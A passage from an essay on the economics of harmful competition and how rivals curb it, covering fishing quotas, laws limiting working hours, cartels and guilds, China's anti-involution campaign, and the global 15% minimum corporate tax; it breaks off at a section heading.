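Some of the states have started to punish overfishing by outsiders. In June 2026, the EU, the UK and Iceland closed their ports to Russian vessels carrying more mackerel than the agreed limit, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). NEAFC voted by majority, with Russia opposed, to set the total catch for 2027 at the level scientists advised. Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год* reports that the decision reserves 1,765 tonnes for Russia, with sanctions if it takes more. That is 0.5% of the total, while Russia took more than 9% of the 2024 catch.

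The governments punishing Russia also have other interests. Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027* reports that the Faroe Islands have agreed to give Russia 4,959 tonnes of mackerel in 2027, nearly three times NEAFC's reserve, in exchange for letting Faroese boats catch cod in Russian waters. The Faroes are keeping their ban on two Russian shipping companies, but they would lose the cod if they cut Russia off altogether.

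Shops can also apply pressure. The Marine Stewardship Council, whose label tells shoppers that fish is sustainable, calculates that fleets overfished mackerel, herring and blue whiting by about 7.5 million tonnes in a decade. Fishnews reports in *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди* that every fishery for the three stocks has lost the label. A country that cut its own quota while its neighbours did not would still lose the label, so the penalty gives each country little reason to cut first.

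### Why halibut was easier

Halibut also cross a border, but only two countries, the United States and Canada, share most of the fishery, and they have managed it through a joint commission since 1923. Each could then divide its part among its own fishers and keep everyone else out. A state can limit competition between boats in its own waters, as Assadi hopes a world government might limit competition between states. Nobody could limit competition for mackerel this way when the fish moved north and Iceland began to catch them.

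Even the halibut result may not carry over to costly values, because limiting a fleet pays for itself, as Gordon's model shows. A country that left its fish in the sea just because its people liked having them there would get no such return, and its neighbours could catch any that crossed the border.

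## Laws that limit working hours

A limit on fishing can pay for itself, but a shorter working week may not, because people mostly want free time for its own sake. Workers who value it can negotiate shorter hours or look for an easier job. They may still need a law, partly because they compete with their colleagues, and whoever goes home first may lose.

### The rat race

In *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, Akerlof (1976) imagined a factory with conveyor belts that run at different speeds. The workers on each belt share the value of what it produces, and the employer cannot tell which workers are more able. At a comfortable speed, able workers would have to share their pay with less able ones, so they choose a faster belt that the others would find too tiring, and work harder than they would like.

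Law firms have a similar problem. Suppose two equally good junior lawyers, called associates, are competing for one partnership worth 40 points. The firm promotes whoever works longer and tosses a coin if they tie. Working 50 hours a week instead of 40 leaves an associate 10 points worse off, after counting the extra pay. The table shows an associate's expected payoff.

| | Rival works 40 hours | Rival works 50 hours |
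|---|---|---|
| **Work 40 hours** | 20 | 0 |
| **Work 50 hours** | 30 | 10 |

Like Rome and China, the associates are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both work 50 hours, and each has the same even chance of promotion as if both had worked 40, but is 10 points worse off. A cap of 40 hours would help them both.

The firm may also learn from the long hours which associates are keen to work. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, point out that partners share their firm's income and so want new partners who will keep working hard. They cannot observe this directly, so they look at billable hours. Suppose the firm promotes anyone who works long enough, and each weekly hour above 40 takes 1 point from a keen associate and 2 from any other. If promotion is again worth 40 points, the keen associates have to work 60 hours before the others give up. A cap would spare them those extra hours,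 but the firm would no longer know who was keen.

Landers and her co-authors asked associates at two large firms what form they would want a 5% raise to take. About two-thirds chose to work 5% fewer hours for the same pay. This result fits the rat-race model but does not rule out other reasons for long hours. *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* argues that heavy workloads help firms discover good partners sooner. If so, some of the extra work is useful.

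Later surveys found similar preferences. In Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007), most associates who wanted shorter hours said they would accept an equal percentage cut in pay. WorkLife's *Gen Z lawyers grapple with work-life balance reality* (2024) reported a survey of more than 500 Gen Z associates in which over half said they would take less pay for fewer billable hours. These preferences may not mean that associates dislike their jobs, since nearly three-quarters called themselves at least somewhat satisfied in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Associates Feel Market Swings as Partners’ Paydays Soar* (2026).

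A firm can try to end competition over hours on its own. BenefitsPRO (2023) describes how Lathrop GPM let associates choose between billing 1,600 and 1,900 hours a year, with lower pay for the shorter track but the same chance of partnership. If the rat-race model is right, partners will still see choosing 1,600 hours as a sign that an associate is less keen, and ambitious associates will avoid that track unless they trust the firm's promise of an equal chance.

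### The Ten Hours Act

Britain's Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day. Mill workers had campaigned for it for years, with help from Tory reformers and from John Fielden, a large cotton manufacturer who took the bill through Parliament. An owner who shortened the day when others did not would have had to compete with mills that ran longer.

In 1837, the economist Nassau Senior predicted that shorter hours would ruin the cotton industry. He calculated that a mill running eleven and a half hours a day made its entire net profit in the last hour, so losing that hour would leave no profit. He wrongly assumed that a mill would spend as much on cotton and other running costs when it produced less. The industry went on growing for decades after the Act.

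Inspectors had been able to enter mills and prosecute their owners since 1833. But some owners kept their mills open much longer than ten hours and moved workers in and out in relays, which made it very hard to prove how long anyone had worked. A court accepted the practice in 1850. Parliament responded by fixing the hours of the day when women and young people could work, though it also made the working day slightly longer. Inspectors could then prove a violation by finding a woman at her machine after closing time.

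### What happened to jobs, pay and output

Modern governments and unions have often shortened the working week, hoping that employers would share the work among more people. To test whether this happens, researchers usually compare changes at firms covered by a new limit with changes elsewhere over the same years.

From 1985, West German unions negotiated cuts in the standard working week industry by industry. *The Response of Wages and Actual Hours Worked* (Hunt 1996) found that in manufacturing, each hour cut from the standard week reduced actual work by 0.85 to 1 hour, and hourly pay rose by 2–3%. That was enough to keep monthly earnings level, since going from 40 hours to 39 requires a rise of about 2.6%. The unions intended the cuts to increase employment, but *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (Hunt 1999) concluded that they may have reduced it.

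France cut its legal workweek from 39 hours to 35 in 2000 for firms with at least 20 workers, and in 2002 for smaller ones. *The 35-hour workweek in France* (Estevão and Sá, 2008) compared the two groups of firms and found no change in total employment, though large firms replaced some workers who had become more expensive.

But the government had also cut payroll taxes for firms that adopted the shorter week. *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the two policies by comparing firms that differed in how many full-time staff they had and how much tax relief they could expect. The shorter week alone would have reduced jobs by 4%, but the tax cuts offset that loss. Each job saved cost the government about 63% of a year's wages.

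The effect of shorter hours is easier to isolate in Portugal because the government did not pay firms to cut the working week from 44 hours to 40. The 1996 law also barred firms from reducing monthly salaries. Asai, Lopes and Tondini (2024), in *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, found that the affected firms' hourly pay rose by about 6% and that they employed about 2% fewer people than they would have otherwise.

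| | Portugal | France, shorter week alone | France, with tax cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hours worked | −9% | −9.5% | −6% |
| Jobs | −2% | −4% | no change |
| Output | −4% | −1.6% | −1% |

The Portuguese output figure is for sales and the French ones are for value added, so the two countries are not strictly comparable. But in all three columns output fell much less than hours did. Firms may have organised work better or bought more machines. Asai and colleagues found larger productivity gains where firms used more capital, but also some gains where they used little, which could mean people were working harder. If so, part of the competition shifted from how long people worked to how hard they worked, which the laws did not regulate.

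### Why studies of the same law disagree

Raposo and van Ours (2008), in *How Working Time Reduction Affects Employment and Earnings*, found that the Portuguese law did not cause the affected workers to lose their jobs. Employment could still have fallen, because firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people, and a study that follows workers who already have jobs does not measure reduced hiring.

In *How a reduction of standard working hours affects employment dynamics* (2010), the same two economists found that employment rose because firms eliminated fewer jobs, a result that is harder to explain away. They compared whole markets, each an industry in one region, while Asai and colleagues compared firms within the same market. Comparing markets can capture jobs that moved between firms, but other differences between markets can distort the result.

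Estimates also depend on which firms a study includes. *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Lopes and Tondini, 2022) found only a small and statistically insignificant fall in jobs, while sales held up. The later paper, which merged this work with Asai's, excluded firms that earlier bargaining had probably influenced. It also looked separately at firms that had agreed to shorter hours before the law. These firms became more productive without losing jobs or sales, probably because the firms that could most easily shorten the week did so first. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how a law will affect other firms.

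This evidence gives little support to the idea that sharing work creates jobs. In *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* (2022), Batut, Garnero and Tondini studied five national reforms between 1995 and 2007. They found that hours fell and hourly pay rose in the industries most affected, but employment did not increase.

### Who gained and who paid

A law limiting working hours could give people time they value even if it failed to create jobs. Japan and South Korea lowered the number of weekly hours after which employers had to pay overtime rates. Kawaguchi, Lee and Hamermesh (2012) estimated in *A Gift of Time* that workers newly covered by the limit worked substantially less. In Japan they spent the time on leisure, and in Korea some of it may have gone on housework. Hamermesh, Kawaguchi and Lee (2017) later found in *Does labor legislation benefit workers?* that life satisfaction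 rose among the workers most likely to be affected.

Lepinteur (2016) found that workers in Portugal and France became more satisfied with their jobs and their leisure after the cuts in working hours. Estevão and Sá found more mixed results in France. Women may have benefited from moving to a shorter week together, but they found no such gain for men, and managers seem to have become worse off.

These results do not establish that the workers were in a rat race. Most of those in Europe received the same monthly pay for less work, which almost anyone would like. The law-firm surveys asked about giving up pay for time, which is closer to what the model predicts, but the choice was hypothetical. A better test would be to shorten everyone's hours, reduce their pay in proportion and see whether they wanted to go back.

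Critics object that these laws stop people from working as long as they want. Some French workers took second jobs or moved to small firms that still had longer hours, which suggests they did not want the extra time off. Defenders can answer that an overtime premium makes long hours more expensive without forbidding them. It resembles Bostrom's tax on outsourcing in this respect. This answer is only partly convincing, because employers facing a high premium may stop offering overtime. In Portugal, where the premium was 50% for the first hour and 75% after that, firms hardly used overtime.

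Another objection, for which the evidence is fairly strong, is that people with secure jobs get the free time while others lose jobs or income. Santos Raposo and van Ours (2010), in *How working time reduction affects jobs and wages*, report that firms in Portugal hired fewer newcomers and that people who already worked less than 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs. In France, Carry and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the lost output came out of lower-skilled workers' total wages and the rest out of company profits. Tax cuts can protect these workers, as they did in France, but then taxpayers pay for the free time.

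### How limits on hours wear away

The European Union's Working Time Directive, adopted in 1993, limits the average week to 48 hours including overtime. At Britain's insistence, it also allows countries to let individual workers waive the limit. In the promotion example, this would restart the competition over hours, because if one associate waived the limit to work 50 hours, the other would have to do the same.

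At first, Britain was almost the only country to use this opt-out widely. Many others adopted it after European courts ruled in 2000 and 2003 that time doctors spend on call at a hospital counts as work. By 2010, the European Commission counted 16 countries that allowed it, most of them only in jobs with a lot of on-call time. The European Parliament tried to abolish the opt-out in 2009, but governments refused, and it is still in the directive. Britain kept both the limit and the opt-out after leaving the EU.

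France loosened its limit in a different way, which Askenazy describes in *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012* as a progressive removal of the 35-hour laws. Overtime still starts at 35 hours, but later governments made it easier and cheaper for firms to use.

Unpaid overtime is harder to detect than rule-breaking at Alanya, where a fisher who found someone else in his spot had every reason to complain. An employee who works unpaid in the evening to win promotion has no reason to report it, and neither does the employer. It harms colleagues who would like to go home, but they may not know about it. In 2019, the EU's highest court ruled that employers must have a system for recording daily hours, but the records are accurate only if people enter the hours they actually work.

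Chinese law sets a standard week of 40 hours and limits overtime to 36 hours a month, but under the "996" schedule, common at technology companies, employees work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. Even with two hours of breaks a day, that is 60 hours of work a week, so an employee reaches the monthly overtime limit in less than two weeks. In 2021, the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry publicised cases to show that such schedules were illegal.

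Enforcement remained weak. Chinese workers cannot form independent unions, and those who complain alone risk losing their jobs. Company employees still worked about 49 hours a week on average in 2024, according to official figures. In 2025, a few large manufacturers began sending staff home earlier as the government campaigned against "involution", its term for exhausting and unproductive competition.

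### Competitors in other countries

Almost all of these studies compare firms or workers within one economy, where the same law eventually covers most of a firm's domestic rivals. They show that a state can shorten the working week without a large loss of output. They provide much less evidence on whether a country can keep its limit when competitors in other countries work longer hours.

Bostrom's argument is about countries that grow more slowly year after year. The French estimates describe a much milder effect, a single drop in output that need not compound. At 2% annual growth, a 1.6% loss sets a country back by about ten months. If growth then continues as before, the country stays about ten months behind.

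But the French data end in 2001, soon after the reform, which is too early to detect a small change in long-run growth. If shorter hours reduced growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year, the economy would be about 10% smaller after a century than it would otherwise have been. The firm-level losses could also overstate or understate the national loss. Some of the lost sales probably went to other firms in the same country, which would reduce the national loss, while sales lost to foreign firms would not come back.

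Some governments have shortened the working week despite competition between countries. Carry and colleagues list recent reforms in Colombia, Chile and Mexico. Mexico's reform, adopted in 2026, cuts the week from 48 hours to 40. Spain's parliament blocked a reduction in 2025, and Brazil's proposal was still pending in July 2026.

The pressure seems greatest where a ten-month delay would matter. South Korea has capped the week at 52 hours, including overtime, since 2018. A government proposal to allow weeks of up to 69 hours failed in 2023 after young workers protested. Chip companies then asked for an exemption for their researchers, arguing that engineers at competitors such as Taiwan's TSMC could work longer when a project required it.

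In 2025, South Korea's labour ministry made it easier for chip researchers to get temporary permission to work up to 64 hours a week, and extended the longest approval from three months to six. In January 2026, the National Assembly passed a law supporting the chip industry, but left out the proposed full exemption from the general limit on working hours. The limit still applies, but researchers in the industry most exposed to foreign competition can get permission to exceed it for months at a time.

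## Guilds, cartels and China's campaign against excessive competition

Governments imposed most limits on working hours, but rivals can also agree on limits themselves. Firms form a *cartel* when they agree to charge more, produce less or stay out of each other's territory, and medieval craftsmen did much the same through their town guilds.

An agreement like this gives its members slack. A workshop owner who no longer fears cheaper rivals can close at dusk or take more care over the work. But the owner can also keep the extra income, or run the workshop badly and still stay in business.

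### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed the evidence and found that the average cartel lasts about five years. Many economists used to think that cartels would collapse quickly because members would secretly undercut each other. About half of the cartels in the review's large samples ended within five years, but between 12% and 37%, depending on the sample, lasted ten years or more. An attempt to fix the price of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, failed within a year because one major producer would not cooperate. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

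The table shows what ended the cartels in two of these samples, one compiled by James Griffin and the other by Suslow, and in a set of detailed case studies.

| Cause | Griffin, 54 cartels | Suslow, 71 cartels | Case studies, 50 cartels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 33%, with disputes | 24%, with disputes | 6% |
| Disputes over terms | counted above | counted above | about 25% |
| New competitors or substitutes | 33% | 15% | just over 33% |
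| Prosecution | counted below | 18% | just over 10% |
| War and other outside events | 50% | 42% | 15% |

Griffin sometimes counted more than one cause for a cartel's end, so his column totals more than 100%. He and Suslow also put secret cheating and open disagreement in one category. The case studies separate them, and in those studies cheating ended only three of 50 cartels. Members more often disagreed over how to divide the market when conditions changed, much as governments have over mackerel fishing.

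Most of what economists know about illegal cartels comes from those prosecutors caught, which may be unusual. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us about the Duration of All Cartels?*, show that this matters less than expected. If all cartels had the same yearly risks of collapse and discovery, prosecutors would catch the same fraction at every age, and the caught cartels would be a representative sample.

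The average lifespan of discovered cartels is misleading only if cartels differ in how stable or how well hidden they are. Stable cartels give prosecutors more years to find them, which makes the average too high. Poorly hidden cartels end sooner and are more likely to be discovered, which makes it too low. Harrington and Wei studied 224 American cartels formed between 1960 and 1985, which had lasted 5.8 years on average, and estimated that the average for all cartels was between about 5.3 and 6.8 years. They also estimated that a cartel had a 17% chance of ending in any year, so about one in six would survive for ten years. They did not correct for official starting dates, which are often too late because they depend on the earliest surviving evidence.

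Cartels were legal in Finland until the early 1990s and could register with the government. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) estimates that a Finnish manufacturing cartel had an 88% chance of surviving each year and would last about 8.5 years. By the end of the 1980s, nearly every manufacturing industry had one. Members rarely took each other to court, so these agreements were close to self-enforcing. American cartels had shorter lives, which may be because they were prosecuted, although the two countries also differ in many other ways.

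Cartels can also learn from failure. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before forming a cartel in 1894. In 1906, with a stronger industry association, they formed another that lasted fifty years.

### Repayment works better than revenge

Successful cartels mostly rely on members watching each other closely and settling differences before anyone retaliates, whereas in repeated-game models the threat of retaliation itself deters cheating. In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, companies shared their monthly sales figures. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less than its quota.

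*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that cartels with a plan for changes in demand were less likely to break up, while cartels that punished suspected cheats were more likely to. The punishment may not have caused the breakups, since an unstable cartel has more cheating to punish. But the finding suggests that few lasting cartels work like two players using Grim, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then never cooperating again.

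The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), whose member governments set quotas for their own oil production, has tried both repayment and punishment. Since 2016, its members have coordinated with Russia and other producers as OPEC+. In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia, the largest member, cut its output by more than two-thirds to support the price while others exceeded their quotas. In late 1985 it gave up and began producing much more, and within months the price of oil fell by more than half. Saudi Arabia raised production again in 2020 after Russia refused a further cut. About five weeks later, Russia and the others agreed to the largest cut in the group's history, though the pandemic had also greatly reduced demand for oil.

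Kazakhstan, a more recent offender, produced 265,000 barrels a day more than its target in November 2025, according to TASS's *OPEC+ surpasses November oil output plan by 23,000 bpd* (2025). The eight countries in the agreement exceeded their joint target by only 23,000, mainly because Russia produced 165,000 less than its quota.

At $60 a barrel, Kazakhstan's extra oil was worth about $16 million a day. If Saudi Arabia had flooded the market and lowered the price by $10, Kazakhstan would have lost about $15 million a day on the rest of its oil. But Saudi Arabia produces about 10 million barrels a day, so the lower price would have cost it about $100 million a day, and its extra sales might not have made up for that loss. Countries that had kept to their quotas would have lost money too.

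OPEC+ instead asked countries that had exceeded their quotas to compensate with later cuts. Kazakhstan promised to produce 83,000 barrels a day below its quota that November and to increase the cut to 669,000 by June 2026, according to Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans* (2025). The June figure is more than two-fifths of Kazakhstan's quota at the start of that year. Such a promise is easy to make when the largest cuts come last, and Kazakhstan was already far behind schedule in the first month.

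In October 2026, some OPEC+ members still owed cuts for past overproduction, according to Nairametrics' *OPEC+ keeps November oil production unchanged at 31.01 million bpd* (2026). The United Arab Emirates was one of the eight countries that set limits in 2025, but it was not among the seven that set them for November.

The extra income from OPEC's higher prices goes to whoever controls the oil, which in most member countries is the state. Rulers decide whether to spend it on schools, undemanding government jobs or weapons. American shale companies also benefit from the higher prices, without agreeing to limit their own production.

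### What private cartels do with the money

Levenstein and Suslow collected reports, mostly from the trade press, that recent international cartels raised prices by 10% to 100%. Some of the increases may have had other causes, such as more expensive raw materials.

Cartel members can lose part of what they gain from an agreement by competing in ways it doesn't cover. After British courts ended most price-fixing agreements in the late 1950s, firms in industries that relied on advertising spent slightly less on it. They had apparently been using advertising to win customers while the agreements kept them from cutting prices. When the German coal and Norwegian cement cartels raised prices, their members built more capacity.

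The economist George Symeonidis found that firms in research-intensive industries produced about as many innovations after the British ban as before it, so the agreements had probably not been paying for much extra research. This is some evidence against the hope of cartels' defenders that secure firms will invest in research, as Alexander thinks the protected Japanese carmakers did.

Some economic historians go further and blame cartels for Britain's slow productivity growth, because protected firms had less reason to cut costs. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Customers pay for that quiet life and might see it as idleness, even though managers may value it for its own sake.

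Workers in the United States shared in the gains from cartels when the government made this a condition of allowing them. A cartel that does not need the government's permission has much less reason to offer its workers anything. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, industries drew up about 700 "codes of fair competition", which exempted them from antitrust law in exchange for higher wages and other rights for employees. Most codes also limited weekly hours. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1935.

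### Who benefited from guilds

Guilds lasted far longer than any modern cartel. Conversable Economist's *economics of medieval guilds* (2019) describes how they were important in Europe from about the 11th century to the 16th and survived in places into the 19th. Many cartels collapse because new competitors enter the market, but a guild could often ask the town council to shut newcomers down. In return, guilds gave rulers taxes, fees and loans. Many guilds also limited how many apprentices a master could take, which made it harder for members to outgrow each other.

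The historian S. R. Epstein thought guilds did enough good to explain why they lasted, and training was an important part of his case. Suppose an apprentice costs his master 10 a year in food and spoiled materials for three years, then earns him 10 a year for four years. The master gains 10 overall. But if a rival hires the apprentice away after the third year, the master loses 30, and a master who expects this will not train anyone. A guild can solve the problem by forbidding its members to hire runaway apprentices.

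Epstein also saw quality control as one of a guild's main purposes, according to *the trouble with guilds*, an account of his dispute with the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie in 2007 and 2008. His main evidence was that many guild rules set standards for goods.

Ogilvie objected that a rule does not prove anyone followed it, and that courts recorded many violations. Epstein's side could answer that these records show guilds catching bad work. A long list of fines is consistent with both views, so it would be more useful to compare goods made under guilds with similar goods made without them.

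*Guilds, Efficiency, and Social Capital* (Ogilvie, 2002), a study of one region of Germany, found little evidence that guilds solved problems with quality, training or innovation. Guilds often let masters' widows run workshops without an apprenticeship but kept out other women whatever their skills. An apprentice's family could also protect the master against losing the apprentice by paying the master in advance, and ordinary courts could enforce the contract.

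Ogilvie later gathered 17,384 observations of guilds from 23 European societies over nine centuries (*Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*). In *The European Guilds* (2019), she concludes that guilds mostly benefited their members at the expense of everyone else. Customers paid more, and most people who might have wanted to practise a trade could not join. Epstein died before he could reply to her criticism of his work. Her evidence seems stronger on who gained, but it does not rule out that some guilds also helped with training.

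Guilds did protect some costly values. In 13th-century Paris, many banned night work, usually because craftsmen made mistakes in poor light, and the ban also gave masters their evenings. Guilds also supported sick members and paid for funerals. The masters wrote the rules and decided who could join, so these benefits went mainly to them and their families. Women who could not join did not share in the free evenings but still had to pay the guild's prices.

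### China's campaign against involution

Chinese officials blame *neijuan*, or involution, for price wars that leave whole industries losing money. A campaign against it intensified in 2025. A revised law on unfair competition took effect that October. It bars online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost and large companies from imposing unreasonable payment terms on small suppliers.

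At the time, Meituan, Alibaba and JD.com were in a food-delivery price war, with discounts so large that some customers got drinks almost free. After regulators summoned them, all three promised in August 2025 to compete more responsibly, but Meituan still reported a large loss for that quarter. Any restraint would have made customers pay more for their meals.

China's six largest producers of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels, tried to form something close to a classic cartel. They planned to raise about $7 billion to buy and shut roughly a third of the country's capacity, according to pv magazine's *China's competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026). Producers outside the plan would have benefited without paying for it. In January 2026, the market regulator warned that the plan risked creating a monopoly. It prohibited agreements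 on prices, output and capacity, although the government had been urging the industry to compete less.

By then the producers had already gained from restraint. Polysilicon prices rose by 38.9% in the first eleven months of 2025, while prices rose by only 2.2% for wafers, the thin slices made from it, and 2.3% for finished solar modules, according to PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon leaders warned off coordination over monopoly concerns* (2026). Wafer makers therefore had to absorb much of the increase.

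The gain did not last. pv magazine's *Compliance premiums lift global polysilicon prices* (2026) reports that polysilicon for high-efficiency panels cost about 53,000 yuan a tonne in January 2026. By August, it cost about 32,000. The regulator's order probably contributed to the fall, but demand was also weak. Eight producers then pledged not to sell below cost, which the industry estimated at 45,000 to 48,000 yuan. World Journal's *中國9成產能多晶矽業者聯合反內捲 8企業共同簽倡議書* notes that the pledge had no legal force.

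In October, leading producers met again in Hangzhou to discuss cutting output, and a price floor of 43,000 yuan was widely reported. Some producers were already quoting about that price, according to SMM's *Weekend Polysilicon Industry Meeting Held Again!*, but no ministry attended the meeting and some in the market doubted the floor would hold. National output fell from 120,400 tonnes in September to about 105,000 in October, according to pv magazine's *Outcome pending on polysilicon action* (2026). It had risen for three months before that, so the August pledge had not by itself reduced production.

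Carmakers found ways around the limits on price-cutting. Selling below cost was already illegal, but companies left discounts or the cost of warranties out of their accounts. Many also paid suppliers late, which let them use the suppliers' money to stay in the price war.

The consultancy Trivium China judged in autumn 2026 that the campaign had not worked. *Beijing's Involution Toolkit*, also from Trivium China, describes how regulators have since turned to areas it had left unregulated. New accounting standards make it easier to spot cars sold at a loss, and big carmakers have promised to pay suppliers within 60 days, compared with an industry average of about 170. From April 2027, the government will also cut a tax rebate that has helped carmakers keep the prices of exported electric cars low.

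Faster payment would give suppliers some financial slack, and higher prices would do the same for carmakers and polysilicon producers, but none of these measures requires companies to use it for shorter hours or anything else their workers value. Polysilicon producers have been losing money for three years, so they will probably use any extra income to cover their losses first. Workers at the plants that close will lose their wages.

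## Tax competition, regulatory races and the global minimum corporate tax

Governments have tried to stop undercutting each other on corporate tax by agreeing on a minimum rate, much as a cartel sets a minimum price. In 2021, more than 135 countries and territories agreed that the largest multinationals should pay at least 15% wherever they operate, and the first countries began charging the tax in 2024.

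### Why two countries undercut each other

The standard theory of tax competition comes from two papers published in 1986, one by John Wilson and the other, *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, by Zodrow and Mieszkowski. In both, people stay where they are, but capital moves to wherever it earns the most after tax.

Suppose two identical countries each have 100 factories and pay for public services with a tax on every factory. Five factories move to the lower-tax country for each point of difference between the two taxes. The first schools and hospitals are worth much more to residents than they cost, but each further unit of spending is worth a little less. When both countries set the tax at 20, each raises 2,000 and the last unit of spending is worth exactly what it costs, so they would choose 20 if they decided together.

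But if both charge 20, either country can gain by cutting its tax to 19. It then taxes 105 factories and loses 5 in revenue, while its residents' income from land and capital rises by about 101. The table shows a country's gains and losses from cutting its tax by 1 while the other keeps its tax unchanged.

| Tax in both countries | Revenue lost | Value of the lost services | Gain in private income |
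|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 101 |
| 15 | 30 | 45 | 101 |
| 10 | 55 | 112 | 101 |

Both countries stop cutting the tax at 10, because a further cut would lose services worth more to residents than what they would gain. Each country still has 100 factories. Compared with a joint tax of 20, its residents have 1,000 more to spend privately but have lost services worth 1,500 to them.

In general, a government stops raising its tax *T* when another unit of services is worth

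1 / (1 − *Tφ*/*K*),

where *K* is the capital in the country and *φ* is how much of it the government expects to lose if the tax rises by 1. In the example, this comes to 1/(1 − 10 × 5/100), or 2, so residents go without any service worth less than twice its cost. If capital could not move, *φ* would be zero and the formula would give 1.

The result depends on governments having no better tax than one on capital. Zodrow and Mieszkowski show that if governments could charge every resident a fixed sum, they would stop taxing capital and provide the right amount of public services. Real governments can also tax wages and sales, so tax competition may lead them to raise workers' taxes instead of cutting services.

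Small countries have more to gain than large ones from undercutting their neighbours' tax rates. Suppose one country has 10 factories, its neighbour has 190 and both charge a tax of 20 per factory. If the small country cuts its tax to 15 and attracts 25 factories, its revenue rises from 200 to 525. The same cut by the large country would attract only the small country's 10 factories, and its revenue would fall from 3,800 to 3,000. Kanbur and Keen (1993), in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, found that the smaller of two countries would lose if both had to adopt a common rate between their existing ones, but that both would gain from a minimum rate in that range. This is one argument for negotiating a minimum instead of a single rate.

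### The case for letting governments compete

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan assume that a government takes as much revenue as it can and spends much of the money on itself. On that assumption, competition between governments for mobile capital protects taxpayers, much as competition between shops protects customers, and an agreement on minimum taxes is a cartel of governments.

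The two-country example gives a very different result if both governments want only revenue. Competition would then bring their taxes down to 20, which happens to be what residents want. If the governments colluded, they could take almost everything the factories earn.

*Optimal fiscal federalism* describes an intermediate view. In its models, a central legislature makes poor spending decisions, so it is better to leave taxes to the regions as long as capital is not very sensitive to tax rates. Nobody can settle in general whether governments tax too much or too little. But Brennan and Buchanan's worry is a weaker objection to a 15% floor than to a common high rate, because most large economies already charge well over 15% despite tax competition.

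### Falling rates and shifted profits

In the early 1980s, the average tax rate on company profits was above 47% in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. By 2021 it was 23.3%, according to *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026).

The cuts in corporate tax rates may well reflect a race to the bottom, but governments could have made them for other reasons, such as a change in prevailing economic ideas. Many governments removed deductions at the same time, and corporate tax revenue in rich countries did not fall as a share of the economy.

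Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano tested for tax competition in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), using data on 21 OECD countries from 1982 to 1999. When other countries' average rate fell by one percentage point, a country tended to cut its own by about 0.7 points. They found this response only among countries that let capital move freely. A fashion for lower rates should also have affected countries with capital controls, so this is fairly good evidence of competition.

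Companies can also move their profits without moving factories. A subsidiary in a low-tax country might own the group's patents, for example, and charge the other subsidiaries for using them. *The Missing Profits of Nations*, by Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, compares foreign-owned companies with local ones. In tax havens, the foreign-owned companies reported far more profit per dollar of wages than local companies did, while in high-tax countries they reported less. The paper estimates that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens. Other economists think the figure is lower, partly because official statistics can count the same profit twice.

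### How the 15% minimum works

In the two-country example, a floor of 15 per factory would give residents three-quarters of what they would gain from a joint tax of 20. But a country that wanted to attract factories would gain even more by ignoring the floor. The global minimum tax, often called Pillar Two, addresses this by letting other countries collect whatever tax a low-tax country leaves uncollected.

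The global minimum tax covers groups with yearly revenue above €750 million. If the tax a group pays in a country is less than 15% of its profit there, it owes a top-up on that profit after subtracting an allowance for real activity. According to Fuest and Neumeier (2022), the allowance started at 10% of payroll and 8% of the value of tangible assets such as buildings and machines, and both percentages fall to 5% over ten years.

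Suppose a German group makes a profit of 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%. It has a payroll of 120 and assets of 100 there, so it can exclude 12 + 8 = 20 of its profit. The top-up is

(15% − 5%) × (100 − 20) = 8.

Including the 5 it already pays, the group pays 13 in total. Once both percentages fall to 5%, it can exclude only 11, and the top-up will be 8.90.

Three rules determine who gets the 8. The low-tax country can collect it first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country, in this case Germany, can collect it. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can share it in proportion to the group's staff and assets there.

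If Germany is going to collect the 8 anyway, the low-tax country cannot attract the group by leaving it uncollected, so it might as well collect the money itself. This reverses the usual position in the coalition models described earlier, where a country often does better by staying out. The reversal depends on another country collecting the 8. If none does, the low-tax country can still attract the group by charging it 5.

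Governments seem to respond to this incentive. Koch and colleagues looked at the ten countries that invest most in each of 104 countries. A country was 7.7 percentage points more likely to have a domestic top-up tax when the share of those investors applying the parent-company rule was 10 percentage points higher. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect from the design.

Profit shifting still saves tax, though less than before. Moving 100 of profit from a country that charges 25% to one that charges 5% used to save a multinational group 20. It now saves 10 if the group has no staff or assets in the second country.

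### The exemption for American companies

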